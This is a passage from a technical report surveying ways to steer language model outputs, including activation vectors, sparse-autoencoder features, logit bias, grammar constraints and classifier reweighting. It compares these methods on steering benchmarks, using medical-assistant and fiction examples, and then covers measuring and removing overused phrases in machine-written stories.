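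A more thorough method chooses a new α for every token. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, first recorded activations from prompts where the model showed the target behaviour. They measured each activation's distance from the group's centre, adjusting for how widely the group spread in each direction, and drew a boundary that contained 95 per cent of the activations. At each token, their program uses the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary or, if none does, the α that brings it closest.

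Suppose, in the two-number example, that the boundary is a circle of radius 1.41 around the plain average, (0, 3). An activation at the technical average, (2, 1), then gets an α of about 1.5. The halfway point, (1, 2), gets about 1, and an activation at the plain average gets about 0.5. On classification and multiple-choice tests with six small models, this method had a better average rank than the fixed strengths and the other adaptive method in the comparison. But it relies on the recorded examples, so if the medical developer records only calm, well-written questions, the boundary may be in the wrong place for a frightened user's message.

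*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes using a second model to move activations back into the normal range after steering. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this gave a better balance between the target concept and fluency, but it requires training and running the second model.

### Learned vectors

Pairs of texts with the same content in two styles take a lot of work to write. If the developer uses unmatched texts instead, such as patient leaflets and journal articles, the vector will pick up differences in subject as well as wording. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) avoids this by training a LoRA addition, the small removable set of weights described in the previous section, on texts in the target style. The method then runs the same text through the model with and without the addition and subtracts the activations. Since the text is identical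 both times, the difference comes from the addition alone. It repeats this for many texts, discards the less consistent parts of the differences, and combines the rest with a form of median, which limits the influence of a few odd texts.

The trained addition isn't needed once the vector exists. Applying the vector at positive strengths produces expert explanations, and applying it at negative strengths produces simple ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, difficulty scored 8.42 out of 10 at the expert end and 2.77 at the simple end. Scientific accuracy was also lower at the simple end, at 6.85 compared with 8.59. The medical developer wants simple explanations, and would have to find out which facts were lost in them.

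### Sparse-autoencoder features

Unlike the methods so far, which look for the direction of a chosen property, a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of directions from the activations, and researchers then try to name them. It is a small network trained to approximate each activation as accurately as it can by adding together a few directions, called features, from a large set. The one in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features and uses 64 of them for each token. That study looked for features associated with recurring habits in machine-written books but did not steer against those habits. A feature that became active just before a stock phrase would be an obvious target for the fiction developer.

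Steering with a feature usually means clamping it, or holding it at a chosen value. If a feature has direction d and its current value is z, clamping it to α changes the activation to

h' = h + (α − z)d

This is the same addition as before, except that the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. Clamping the feature to zero removes its contribution.

The hard part is knowing what a feature does. Researchers often ask a language model to name each feature from the texts where it is active, but a feature that is active on text about baseball won't necessarily make the model write about baseball. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to user-assigned topic tags on online forum posts, kept those that also had enough influence on the output, and chose a separate strength for each. On a standard benchmark, these features steered nearly as well as LoRA,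 though prompting still did better. An earlier study had found autoencoders disappointing on the same benchmark, so at least part of that failure came from poorly labelled and selected features.

Choosing the strength is also a problem when steering with features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven kinds of questions. A higher strength made the questions match the requested kind more closely but also made them less fluent. Four of the seven kinds reached a match score above 0.9 out of 1, and the weakest reached only about 0.6.

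### Steering a few attention heads

Most of these methods add the vector to the model's main stream of activations, which carries everything the model has computed so far, from grammar to facts. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspected that this was why strong steering made text incoherent, and looked for a narrower place to intervene. Each layer draws information from earlier tokens through several units called attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three heads in one layer contributed most to all six personas tested, including a humorous one and a passionate one.

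Two further experiments support this. Switching off the high-scoring heads in the Qwen model sharply weakened the persona, while switching off random heads did not. Steering only the heads also left the text more coherent. Among answers with a coherence score of at least 80 out of 100, applying the vector to the heads gave the humorous persona an average score of 60.7 on Qwen, compared with 17.8 when it was applied to the main stream at the end of the layer. Steering the heads gave the best trade-off in 20 of 24 comparisons across the two models.

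The same experiments show that a multiple-choice exam can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing. For most personas, scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, barely changed even when the steering was strong enough to make the model's prose incoherent. The medical developer could therefore steer the assistant, see it pass an exam as before, and release it without noticing that patients can't follow its answers. Two larger models also had heads of this kind, but they were spread over several layers, so the pattern of just three heads may hold only for small models.

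### Logit bias and grammar constraints

Guided decoding changes how the next token is chosen, without changing the activations. The simplest form, logit bias, adds a fixed number to the logit of a particular token. Adding b multiplies the token's odds against all the others by *e* to the power of b. In the four-word example in the first section, subtracting 2 from the logit of "all" cuts its probability from 0.44 to about 0.10, and subtracting an enormous number bans the word.

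Logit bias suits single words better than phrases. In fiction, banning "testament" to prevent "a testament to her courage" would also block "last will and testament". Banning a whole phrase requires a program that detects the completed phrase, then goes back and rewrites it. This method is described with the evidence on overused phrases.

A grammar constraint bans tokens according to a set of rules about form. The rules might require every answer to begin with the label "Emergency", "See a doctor" or "Care at home". At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. The finished text is then certain to have the right form, as long as the model isn't cut off before the end.

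Restricting a model to a fixed set of labels can make its answer misleading. Suppose the only labels allowed are "Care at home", "See a doctor" and "Emergency". Without the constraint, the model would have started with a question about the user's age 70 per cent of the time, "Care at home" 15 per cent, "See a doctor" 10 per cent and "Emergency" 5 per cent. The constraint rules out the question and raises "Care at home" to 50 per cent, so the user gets a firm label from a model that would usually have asked for more information. The developer could fix this by adding a fourth label, "I need to ask you something first".

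### Reweighting by a classifier

Lists and rules can't capture a property such as politeness, which depends on context. A classifier can estimate how likely it is that a text has the property, and a program can combine this estimate with the model's own probabilities using Bayes' rule:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)

Here x is a possible next token, c is the property, and p(x) is the model's probability for the token. The classifier estimates p(c | x), the probability that a text continuing with this token will have the property. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the probabilities add up to 1.

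| Next term | Model's probability | Classifier's score for "plain" | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart attack | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 67% |
| myocardial infarction | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 33% |

The plain term, "heart attack", is now twice as likely as the technical one, which was more likely before steering. Squaring the classifier's scores strengthens the steering and would raise the probability of "heart attack" to 86 per cent. The classifier has to judge unfinished text, which is difficult, and it has to do so for many candidate words at every step.

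*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of the idea. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired property. GeDi makes this estimate with a second language model, by comparing how probable the text would be with the property and without it. DExperts uses two extra models, one trained on text with the property and one on text without, and raises the logits of tokens to which the first gives a higher probability than the second does. All three methods need extra models, and GeDi and DExperts have to run theirs at every token.

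### Steering with word counts

An and colleagues replaced the extra models with a table of word counts. Using news articles rewritten at three reading levels, they scored each token by how much more often it appears at one level than at the others, and lowered the scores of rare tokens because their counts are unreliable. At each step, their program adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the model's 100 most likely. If two words are equally likely and only one gets this increase, their probabilities become 82 and 18 per cent, the same shift as in the heart attack example.

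Restricting the bonus to likely tokens keeps a word like "tummy" out of sentences where it makes no sense. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, recognised the intended reading level in 65 per cent of texts when the bonus was 1.0 and 85 per cent when it was 1.5, but the figure fell again with larger bonuses. Three human readers recognised it in 78 per cent of the elementary texts, 63 per cent of the intermediate ones and 73 per cent of the advanced ones. Using a table for the wrong level cut accuracy on elementary texts from 92 to 10 per cent, which shows that the effect comes from the table itself. These tests measured only whether a text seemed to be at the right level, not whether a simplified article was still true.

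Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, had far less success with a similar idea. Ahmed counted which words follow which in *Don Quixote*, in news headlines and in scientific abstracts, and used the counts to adjust the logits of TinyLlama, a very small model. The adjustment helped in only one setting, with *Don Quixote* at a low strength. High strengths produced incoherent or endlessly repeating text.

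The formula may be the cause. It adds the logarithm of a word's probability in the style texts, multiplied by the strength, to the word's logit, and leaves words missing from the counts unchanged. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, the formula lowers the logits of the words the style texts use. This would explain why the output shared fewer words with the target style as the strength rose. The result is therefore weak evidence against steering with word counts in general, but it shows how easily a small error in such a method can go unnoticed when nobody reads the output.

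### When these methods are worth the trouble

One advantage of these methods is that the developer can finely adjust how strongly they steer the model. A model may treat the vague instruction "write somewhat more plainly" much like "write plainly", but a developer can raise the steering strength from 0.4 to 0.5. The developer can also lower it for one user or turn steering off immediately. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and a steering vector usually needs less data than fine-tuning.

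Steering vectors also take up no room in the prompt. Models follow fewer of their instructions as the list gets longer, so moving the style rules out of the prompt could help the model follow the rules about emergencies. The program adds the vector at every token, so it changes the activations by the same amount in the fiftieth turn as in the first. The developer would still have to measure whether the effect on the text stays the same over a long conversation.

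Many developers cannot use these methods because they lack the necessary access to the model. Activation steering requires software that can change a model's activations as it runs, and classifier guidance requires the logits.

Finding a good layer and strength also takes work, and settings that suit one model or property may not suit another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that effectiveness can also vary with the prompt template and the data. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) first tested every combination of 22 layers and five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour. They then tried a shortcut, scoring each layer by how cleanly the two sets of recorded activations separate along the steering vector. The score is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each set, so averages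 2 apart with a spread of 0.65 give a score of about 3.1. This requires no further runs of the model because the activations are already recorded.

Testing only the three layers with the highest scores took 15 runs. This shortcut achieved a median of 97 per cent of the full search's improvement in multiple-choice tests, and 90 to 100 per cent in open-ended answers, depending on how Hundia and colleagues built the vector. It did worst with hallucination, where one model reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent using the best layer. They also tried to predict from the activations which individual answers the steering would work on, but couldn't do so reliably for open-ended answers. A developer therefore can't count on this method to flag the answers where steering has failed.

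Some targets don't suit a vector, however well the developer tunes it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that activation steering works well for general dispositions such as personality traits, but badly for exact formatting or for roles that depend on knowledge. So the medical developer might use a vector for warmth or plain wording, and a grammar constraint for the label at the top of the answer. The medical facts would still have to come from the model's training or the reference documents.

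## Benchmark comparisons of steering methods

Most of the results above come from tests that researchers designed for their own method, so scores from different tests can't be compared. A steering benchmark runs many methods on the same models, with the same tasks and scoring.

### AxBench

Later comparisons mostly extend the design that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in *AxBench* (2025). *AxBench* steered two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, toward 500 concepts. A concept is a topic or a feature of text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that the steered model has to work into its answers to ordinary requests.

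For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary ones. Most of the activation methods built their vectors from these examples. The steered model then answered ten requests at each of 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the requests to choose the strength and the other five to score the method. The prompting baseline instead put a short instruction before the request, which a language model had written for each concept.

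A model judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the concept appeared, whether the answer related to the request, and how fluent it was. The table shows the combined scores, also out of 2, for vectors added at layer 20.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to activations at several layers | 0.722 | 0.777 |
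| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on the examples | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe, a direction trained to recognise the concept | 0.091 | 0.108 |

Prompting outperformed the other steering methods on both models, narrowly on the smaller one and by a wide margin on the larger one, which was better at following instructions.

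The linear probe scored low on steering even though it was one of the best methods at recognising concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, it ranked the text with the concept higher about 94 per cent of the time. A direction that reliably identifies a property may therefore be nearly useless for producing it, so a developer has to test identification and steering separately.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen's later results, described in the previous section, support this.

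### How the combined score works

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three separate scores. For concept C, relevance I and fluency F, it is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. Suppose the medical developer steers toward plain wording, and treats that as the concept.

| Plain wording | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
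| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

The last row could describe a plain, fluent answer to a question that the user didn't ask. Its ordinary average would be two-thirds of the maximum score, but its harmonic mean is zero. A method therefore can't score highly by pushing the concept into every sentence at the expense of everything else.

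The second and third rows have the same total, though one answer is only partly in plain words and the other barely addresses the question. The separate scores matter as much as the total because they show a developer which of these happened. Similarly, a mean of 0.178 over many answers could come from about 9 per cent of them scoring 2 and the rest scoring 0, rather than from every answer being slightly steered.

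### From a general aim to an exact word

A developer may want to steer a model toward something as broad as a warm tone or as specific as one particular word. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests how much this specificity matters. It covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) at three levels of detail, with eight targets at each level of each domain.

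| Level | Personality | Sentiment | Features of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Show autonomy | Show high enthusiasm | Be more redundant |
| Way of doing it | Describe decisions as one's own | Use celebratory emphasis | Paraphrase straight away |
| Exact wording | Use "self-authored" | Use "hooray" | Use "(i.e.," |

Xu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 0 to 4 for concept, instruction following and fluency. On Gemma 2 9B, the harmonic mean of these scores, averaged over all domains and levels, was 3.10 for a plain prompt and 3.12 for a prompt with three examples. RePS, a vector learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, averaged 2.56, and mean-difference vectors averaged 1.98.

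| Method on Gemma 2 9B | General aim | Way of doing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Learned vector | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

For a general aim, the vectors did as well as the prompt. For an exact word, Xu and colleagues report that the mean-difference vector scored 0.07, no better than the unsteered model. With exact words, the learned vector kept part of its effect on Gemma but averaged only about 1.0 on the other two models.

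This is probably because adding a vector raises the probability of many related words at once, as in the earlier example where one vector favoured plain terms in general. A model steered towards enthusiasm can express it in dozens of ways, and the vector doesn't make it choose "hooray". Increasing the vector's strength makes the text more enthusiastic but eventually lowers its quality.

This matters to the fiction developer, whose style guide may include rules such as "never use this phrase". SteerEval tested only whether a method could make a model include a word, so it is indirect evidence about excluding one. But a vector that can't add a specific word is unlikely to be able to remove one. Steering away from "a testament to" would probably make the prose less solemn overall without fully eliminating the phrase.

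An instruction is a better choice but won't be perfect either. A required word has to appear only once, while a banned phrase has to stay out of every sentence of a long story. More direct evidence is in the section on instructions, where GPT-4o avoided banned words 95 per cent of the time, which implies regular failures in a large set of stories. A program can find an exact phrase with certainty, so the developer can also search the finished text.

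### Vectors that imitate a prompt

If prompting works better than vectors, one response is to measure how a prompt changes the activations and copy that change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write an answer with a steering instruction in its prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows how much the instruction moved the activation at each token.

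An ordinary steering vector shifts every token by the same amount. The instruction barely changed some tokens and strongly changed others, especially at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could go either way. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a vector v together with a gate, g, that sets the size of the shift from the activation h itself:

h' = h + α g(h) v, where g(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

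Here b is a trained number, w is a list of trained numbers, one for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier example, v was (−2, 2) and α was 0.5. If the gate is 0 at "Pain that spreads to your", the activation doesn't change. If the gate is 2 just before the model chooses between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the activation moves by (−2, 2). In their persona and format tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained only on answers where the instruction had worked, so the vector could do better than the prompt it imitates.

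On AxBench's measures, the best version, which applies a gated vector at every layer, scored 0.871 on the 2B model, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 1.075. However, its answers on the 2B model were noticeably less relevant to the request. It also beat prompting on all three models in a test of personality traits when the steering strength was set so that both methods produced equally coherent text. The margin was about one point out of 100 on two models and 12 points on the third.

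Format instructions were harder to imitate with a vector. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting satisfied 85.7 per cent of them and the best vector 71.9 per cent. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify the number. Combining a vector with the instruction satisfied 93.1 per cent, with almost no loss of coherence. On the other three models, combining the instruction with the same type of vector raised accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points but made the text less coherent.

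These results weaken the claim that activation steering is inherently worse than prompting. However, the method needs a prompt that already works at least some of the time, access to the model's activations, and a training run for each target. A developer with a good prompt may not find a gain of 0.045 points out of 2 worth that effort.

### SteerScope

AxBench's combined score measures damage only to relevance and fluency, so a vector could make a model worse at arithmetic or more willing to help with dangerous requests without lowering the score. *FaithSteer-Bench* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether steering preserves a model's abilities and still works when conditions change. But it tests each method at only one calibrated strength, according to Yang and colleagues, and the ranking of two methods can reverse at another.

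Yang and colleagues built a broader benchmark, SteerScope, and used it for the language comparison described in the first section. They tested 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models: 19 that change activations, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tried up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method. The training examples covered 500 concepts, but only 20 for full fine-tuning, to save computing time.

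The benchmark has 15 measures. One is how clearly the concept appears, and eleven cover side effects:

| Area | Measures |
|---|---|
| Language | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance to the request, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following format instructions |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful requests answered, harmless requests refused, truthfulness, two measures of social bias |

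The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets. Yang and colleagues ran the more resource-intensive side-effect tests on 50 concepts and the others on all 500.

To compare methods, they expressed each side effect as a share of its scale and averaged the eleven, so a result of 0.12 means the measures got worse by 12 percentage points on average. They plotted this average against the gain in the target concept at each strength. **On both models, no activation method raised the concept score more than prompting did without also causing more side effects.** At the strength that gave its best combined score, the prompt-imitating vector raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and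 0.12.

Weighting all eleven measures equally is debatable, since few developers care equally about arithmetic and refusals. Yang and colleagues checked whether the weighting mattered by drawing a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, on both models, no other method beat prompting on both the concept and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, as might suit a developer with narrower concerns, the share fell to 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger.

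The average also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. A value of 0.09 could mean that all eleven measures fell by nine points, or that one fell from perfect to zero and the rest stayed the same. The medical developer would need to look at each measure separately.

SteerScope is compatible with the results of Heyman and Vandeputte. In Yang and colleagues' English test on the larger model, the prompt-imitating vector improved AxBench's combined score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for prompting. The two papers count different losses. The result also depends on the amount of training data. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, prompting did better on both models, with 1.06 against 0.91 on the larger one.

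Another advantage of activation steering is its adjustable strength, which Yang and colleagues agree is useful for reaching strong effects. At low strength, some vectors even improved scores on unrelated tests, and in a check on general knowledge the gains disappeared when they reversed the vector. But their finding also means that a developer who increases the strength to get a stronger effect than prompting offers should expect side effects.

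### Prompts in other languages

The results in the first section were for one simple method on the smaller model. The table compares six methods on Gemma 2 9B. Gains and losses are in points out of 2, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. The last column is the share of the English improvement in the combined score that remained in other languages.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Improvement kept |
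|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% |
| One fixed instruction for all concepts | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 86% |
| Prompt-imitating vector | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% |
| HyperSteer, vectors made by a second network | 1.25 | 1.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 76% |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% |

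Answers in the other languages expressed the concept about as strongly as answers in English, but they were less relevant with all six methods. Some vectors worked less well on the smaller model. The mean-difference vector kept only 46 per cent of its improvement there, while the prompt written for each concept kept all of its own.

The table also shows that the results of prompting depend heavily on the prompt. The fixed instruction was to include the concept even where it made no sense. It produced more of the concept than any vector in the table, but in English it reduced relevance over ten times as much as the prompts written for each concept. A benchmark that includes only one prompt can therefore overstate or understate how well prompting works.

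### Steered summaries

Summarising is closer to what products do than the artificial task of adding a bridge to unrelated answers, and a summary's facts can be checked against the source text. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chat conversations, news stories and scientific papers toward a topic, a positive or negative tone, simpler or harder language, or toxicity. They used mean-difference vectors, each built from 100 pairs of texts, on 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

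Moderate strengths changed the topic, tone and reading level as intended. Above a strength of about 2, where 1 means adding the vector once, the models began to invent facts that suited the target. For example, a summary steered toward a positive tone might include a happy event that the article never mentioned. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the target. Steering the tone led to more invention than steering the reading level, and summary quality fell less in larger models than in small ones.

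The first stage is more dangerous for the medical developer because the text still reads well. An assistant steered toward reassurance could tell a patient that a test result was normal when the patient had not mentioned a test. Nobody would notice the error from the tone, so the developer has to check the facts in steered answers against the source or the unsteered answer.

Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but on small models it changed them less than steering vectors did. On larger models the two methods gave about equal control. Combining them worked best. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted the tone as far as the vector alone did at about 1.5, and 0.5 is well below the strengths that badly degraded the summaries. At high strengths the combination lost its advantage and damaged the text even more. These results agree with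 Heyman and Vandeputte's on format instructions, and suggest using a vector to reinforce a prompt instead of replacing it.

Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at tokens where the model was already close to the target. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect.

### Several goals at once

Developers usually want to control more than one property. Chang and colleagues, whose measure of side effects appears in the first section, asked models to change three of their four text properties at once. They compared three ways to improve the results, none of which was activation steering. Their main measure is the distance between the requested property values and those of the text the model produced. In the earlier invented example, where the user wanted difficulty 0.7 and formality 0.3 and got 0.6 for both, the distance is 0.32.

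More detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to what the user had asked for, but the side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request worked better. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median distance of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Further gains took many more attempts, since doubling the number reduced the distance by 0.031 at most. The approach also requires a program that can measure the error in each attempt, which exists for reading difficulty but not for a missed emergency.

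The third approach was reinforcement learning, with the distance as a penalty. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, training cut the average distance from 0.300 to 0.119, which was better than the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Sideways movement didn't improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160, but the untrained model's figure was artificially low because it sometimes copied the source text. The trained model stopped doing this. When Chang and colleagues penalised only sideways movement, it almost vanished, but the average distance rose to 0.386 because the model no longer made the changes that users wanted.

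Some combinations of goals were harder to meet than others. Llama 3.3 70B had a median distance of 0.404 when asked for text that was both harder to read and more formal, or both easier to read and less formal. The distance was 0.535 when the two properties had to move in opposite directions. A hospital that wants letters in easy words but a formal tone is making the more difficult kind of request. The combination may fail even if each property passes when its developer tests them separately.

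### Small models, short answers and model judges

AxBench and SteerScope used only two models, both from 2024, and SteerEval added two others of similar age and size. These models are far weaker than those in current products. In both AxBench and the summary study, using a larger model improved prompting more than it improved steering with vectors, so prompting's advantage may be greater in the strongest models. But larger models also tolerated steering better, which suggests the advantage may be smaller. Outside researchers can't settle the question for models whose weights are private.

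Most of the scores come from model judges. Wu and colleagues compared their judge with five people, who each rated 30 answers. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the people's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The judge therefore agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other, which was not very closely. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random disagreement but not a consistent bias in the judge. Chang and colleagues avoided using a model judge by scoring with fixed formulas, which can measure sentence length but not whether a sentence is true.

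Most answers in AxBench and SteerScope were also no longer than 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Answers this short can't show whether a story becomes repetitive or whether a patient's third question gets a worse answer than the first. SteerEval, too, used single requests with one target at a time.

The benchmarks differ from the two products in this report mainly in their targets. In the benchmarks, steering adds a concept to an answer, and the relevance score measures only whether the answer is on topic. If someone describes a heart attack and the steered assistant recommends an antacid in plain, fluent English, the answer could get full marks, with 2 each for wording, relevance and fluency. The medical developer can still compare a prompt and a vector on the same cases at several strengths, but a clinician has to decide what counts as a correct answer. The fiction developer needs to remove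 phrases rather than add a concept, and the first step is to find out which phrases the model overuses.

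## Counting and removing overused phrases in fiction

A fiction developer could list clichés from memory, but each model has its own favourites, and some become noticeable only after many stories. A more systematic method is to compare how often a pattern appears in the model's writing and in human writing:

ratio = frequency in model text / frequency in human text

A phrase that appears 50 times per million words in the model's stories and once per million in human stories has a ratio of 50.

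In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used these ratios to find and remove overused patterns, often called "slop". They gave each model 2,000 creative writing prompts from Reddit. They took the human frequencies for single words from wordfreq, a library of word frequencies in many kinds of text, and those for phrases from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. They removed common words such as "against" and "her" before counting, so the trigram (three-word phrase) "heart hammered ribs" stands for "her heart hammered against her ribs". The table gives some results for Gemma 3 12B.

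| Pattern | Ratio to human text |
|---|---|
| Elara (a name) | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |

A pattern that the model rarely produces can still have a high ratio if human writers hardly ever use it, so the developer also needs the raw count. Mistral Small 3.1 produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts, which a regular reader would notice. Paech and colleagues also required each pattern to appear in response to at least three prompts, because otherwise the name of a heroine in one long story could top the list.

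Many models overuse the same words and phrases. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models compared, and "voice barely whisper" was among the top phrases for 46. But the lists differed between model families, so a list made for one company's model may work poorly for another's.

### The choice of human text

A ratio depends heavily on the human text used for comparison, especially when the pattern is rare. The ratios below, calculated from figures in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), show this. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current models for 20,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story", and compared word frequencies with those in several collections. The last two columns use fiction from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Pre-training data is mostly web text, and post-training data consists of the examples used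 to turn the model into an assistant.

| Word | Published novels | Reddit stories | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | over 24,000 | about 40,000 | 1,000 | 11 |
| Elias | 900 | 1,900 | 610 | 46 |
| lighthouse | 550 | 1,000 | 650 | 300 |
| baker | 8 | 26 | 15 | 14 |

The Reddit collection contains 272,600 stories, but "Elara" appears only six times, in three of them. One more story that used the name 30 times would have cut the ratio to a sixth. Gemma's ratio of 85,513 is probably just as sensitive to small changes in the data. It also comes from comparing fiction with general text. Words like "shimmered" and "stammered" are rarer in general text than in stories by people, so part of their ratios reflects the genre.

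The developer should compare how often words and phrases appear in the model's stories and in human stories of the same genre. A very large ratio suggests that a word or phrase is badly overused, but the developer shouldn't rely on the exact number. Averages over several models can also mislead, because models can differ widely. The name "Elara" appeared about 6,600 times per million words in OLMo's stories and fewer than three times per million in Claude Haiku 4.5's.

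### Naming forbidden words in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to put the list in the prompt and tell the model to avoid the phrases on it. But mentioning a phrase may make the model more likely to use it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "Pink Elephant Problem" to the task of getting a model to avoid one subject and discuss another instead.

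*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested bans on single words with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. Each of 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the instruction banned that word. The model broke the ban in 5 per cent of answers when it would have given the word less than 20 per cent of the time without the ban, and in 44 per cent when it would have given the word at least 80 per cent of the time.

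The ban had raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of the prompts where it failed, and in 13 per cent of those where it worked. Most failures happened because the ban didn't lower the probability enough. Among words that were unlikely to begin with, a few large increases cancelled out many small decreases. This suggests leaving words the model seldom uses out of the prompt. The test was unusually hard, because the model had to answer in one word and couldn't rephrase.

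*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rebound in most of the nine open-weight models it tested with the instruction "do not mention X". The study measured only the probability of X, not whether the models wrote it, and many of the models were old or very small. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest, showed little or no rebound.

Tests of finished text are more encouraging. In the study of multiple instructions described earlier, Vasileva found that 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, avoided a forbidden word 98 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, and about 90 per cent across prompts with up to 12 rules. However, the models might have avoided some of those words without being told to.

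*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested words that models were likely to use. Two models played Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words. Naming the forbidden words in the prompt helped these models avoid them far more than it hurt. Gemma 3 4B avoided them on 34.0 per cent of the cards when the prompt didn't mention them and on 91.2 per cent when it listed them. GPT-OSS-20B avoided them on 97.4 per cent when it could reason first and on 72.2 per cent when it couldn't.

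A model can avoid banned words and still write in the style the ban was meant to remove. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of an AI companion, examined a prompt that banned lyrical language and named specific words. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer in the companion's replies than in diary-like entries written without the ban. The two kinds of text differ in other ways, so the ban may not explain the whole gap. Some lyricism remained in the replies through other words, and users noticed it.

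The audit also found that 99.5 per cent of the diary-like entries opened with one of two stock phrases. The auditors first blamed the model, then discovered that the prompt had included those two openings as examples. A developer who finds a cliché should check the prompt before trying to change the model.

### Banning tokens

The logit bias described earlier can ban a token, but many tokens are only pieces of words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first piece also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. Blocking the second piece instead would let the model start the word with "cat" and then force it to continue awkwardly.

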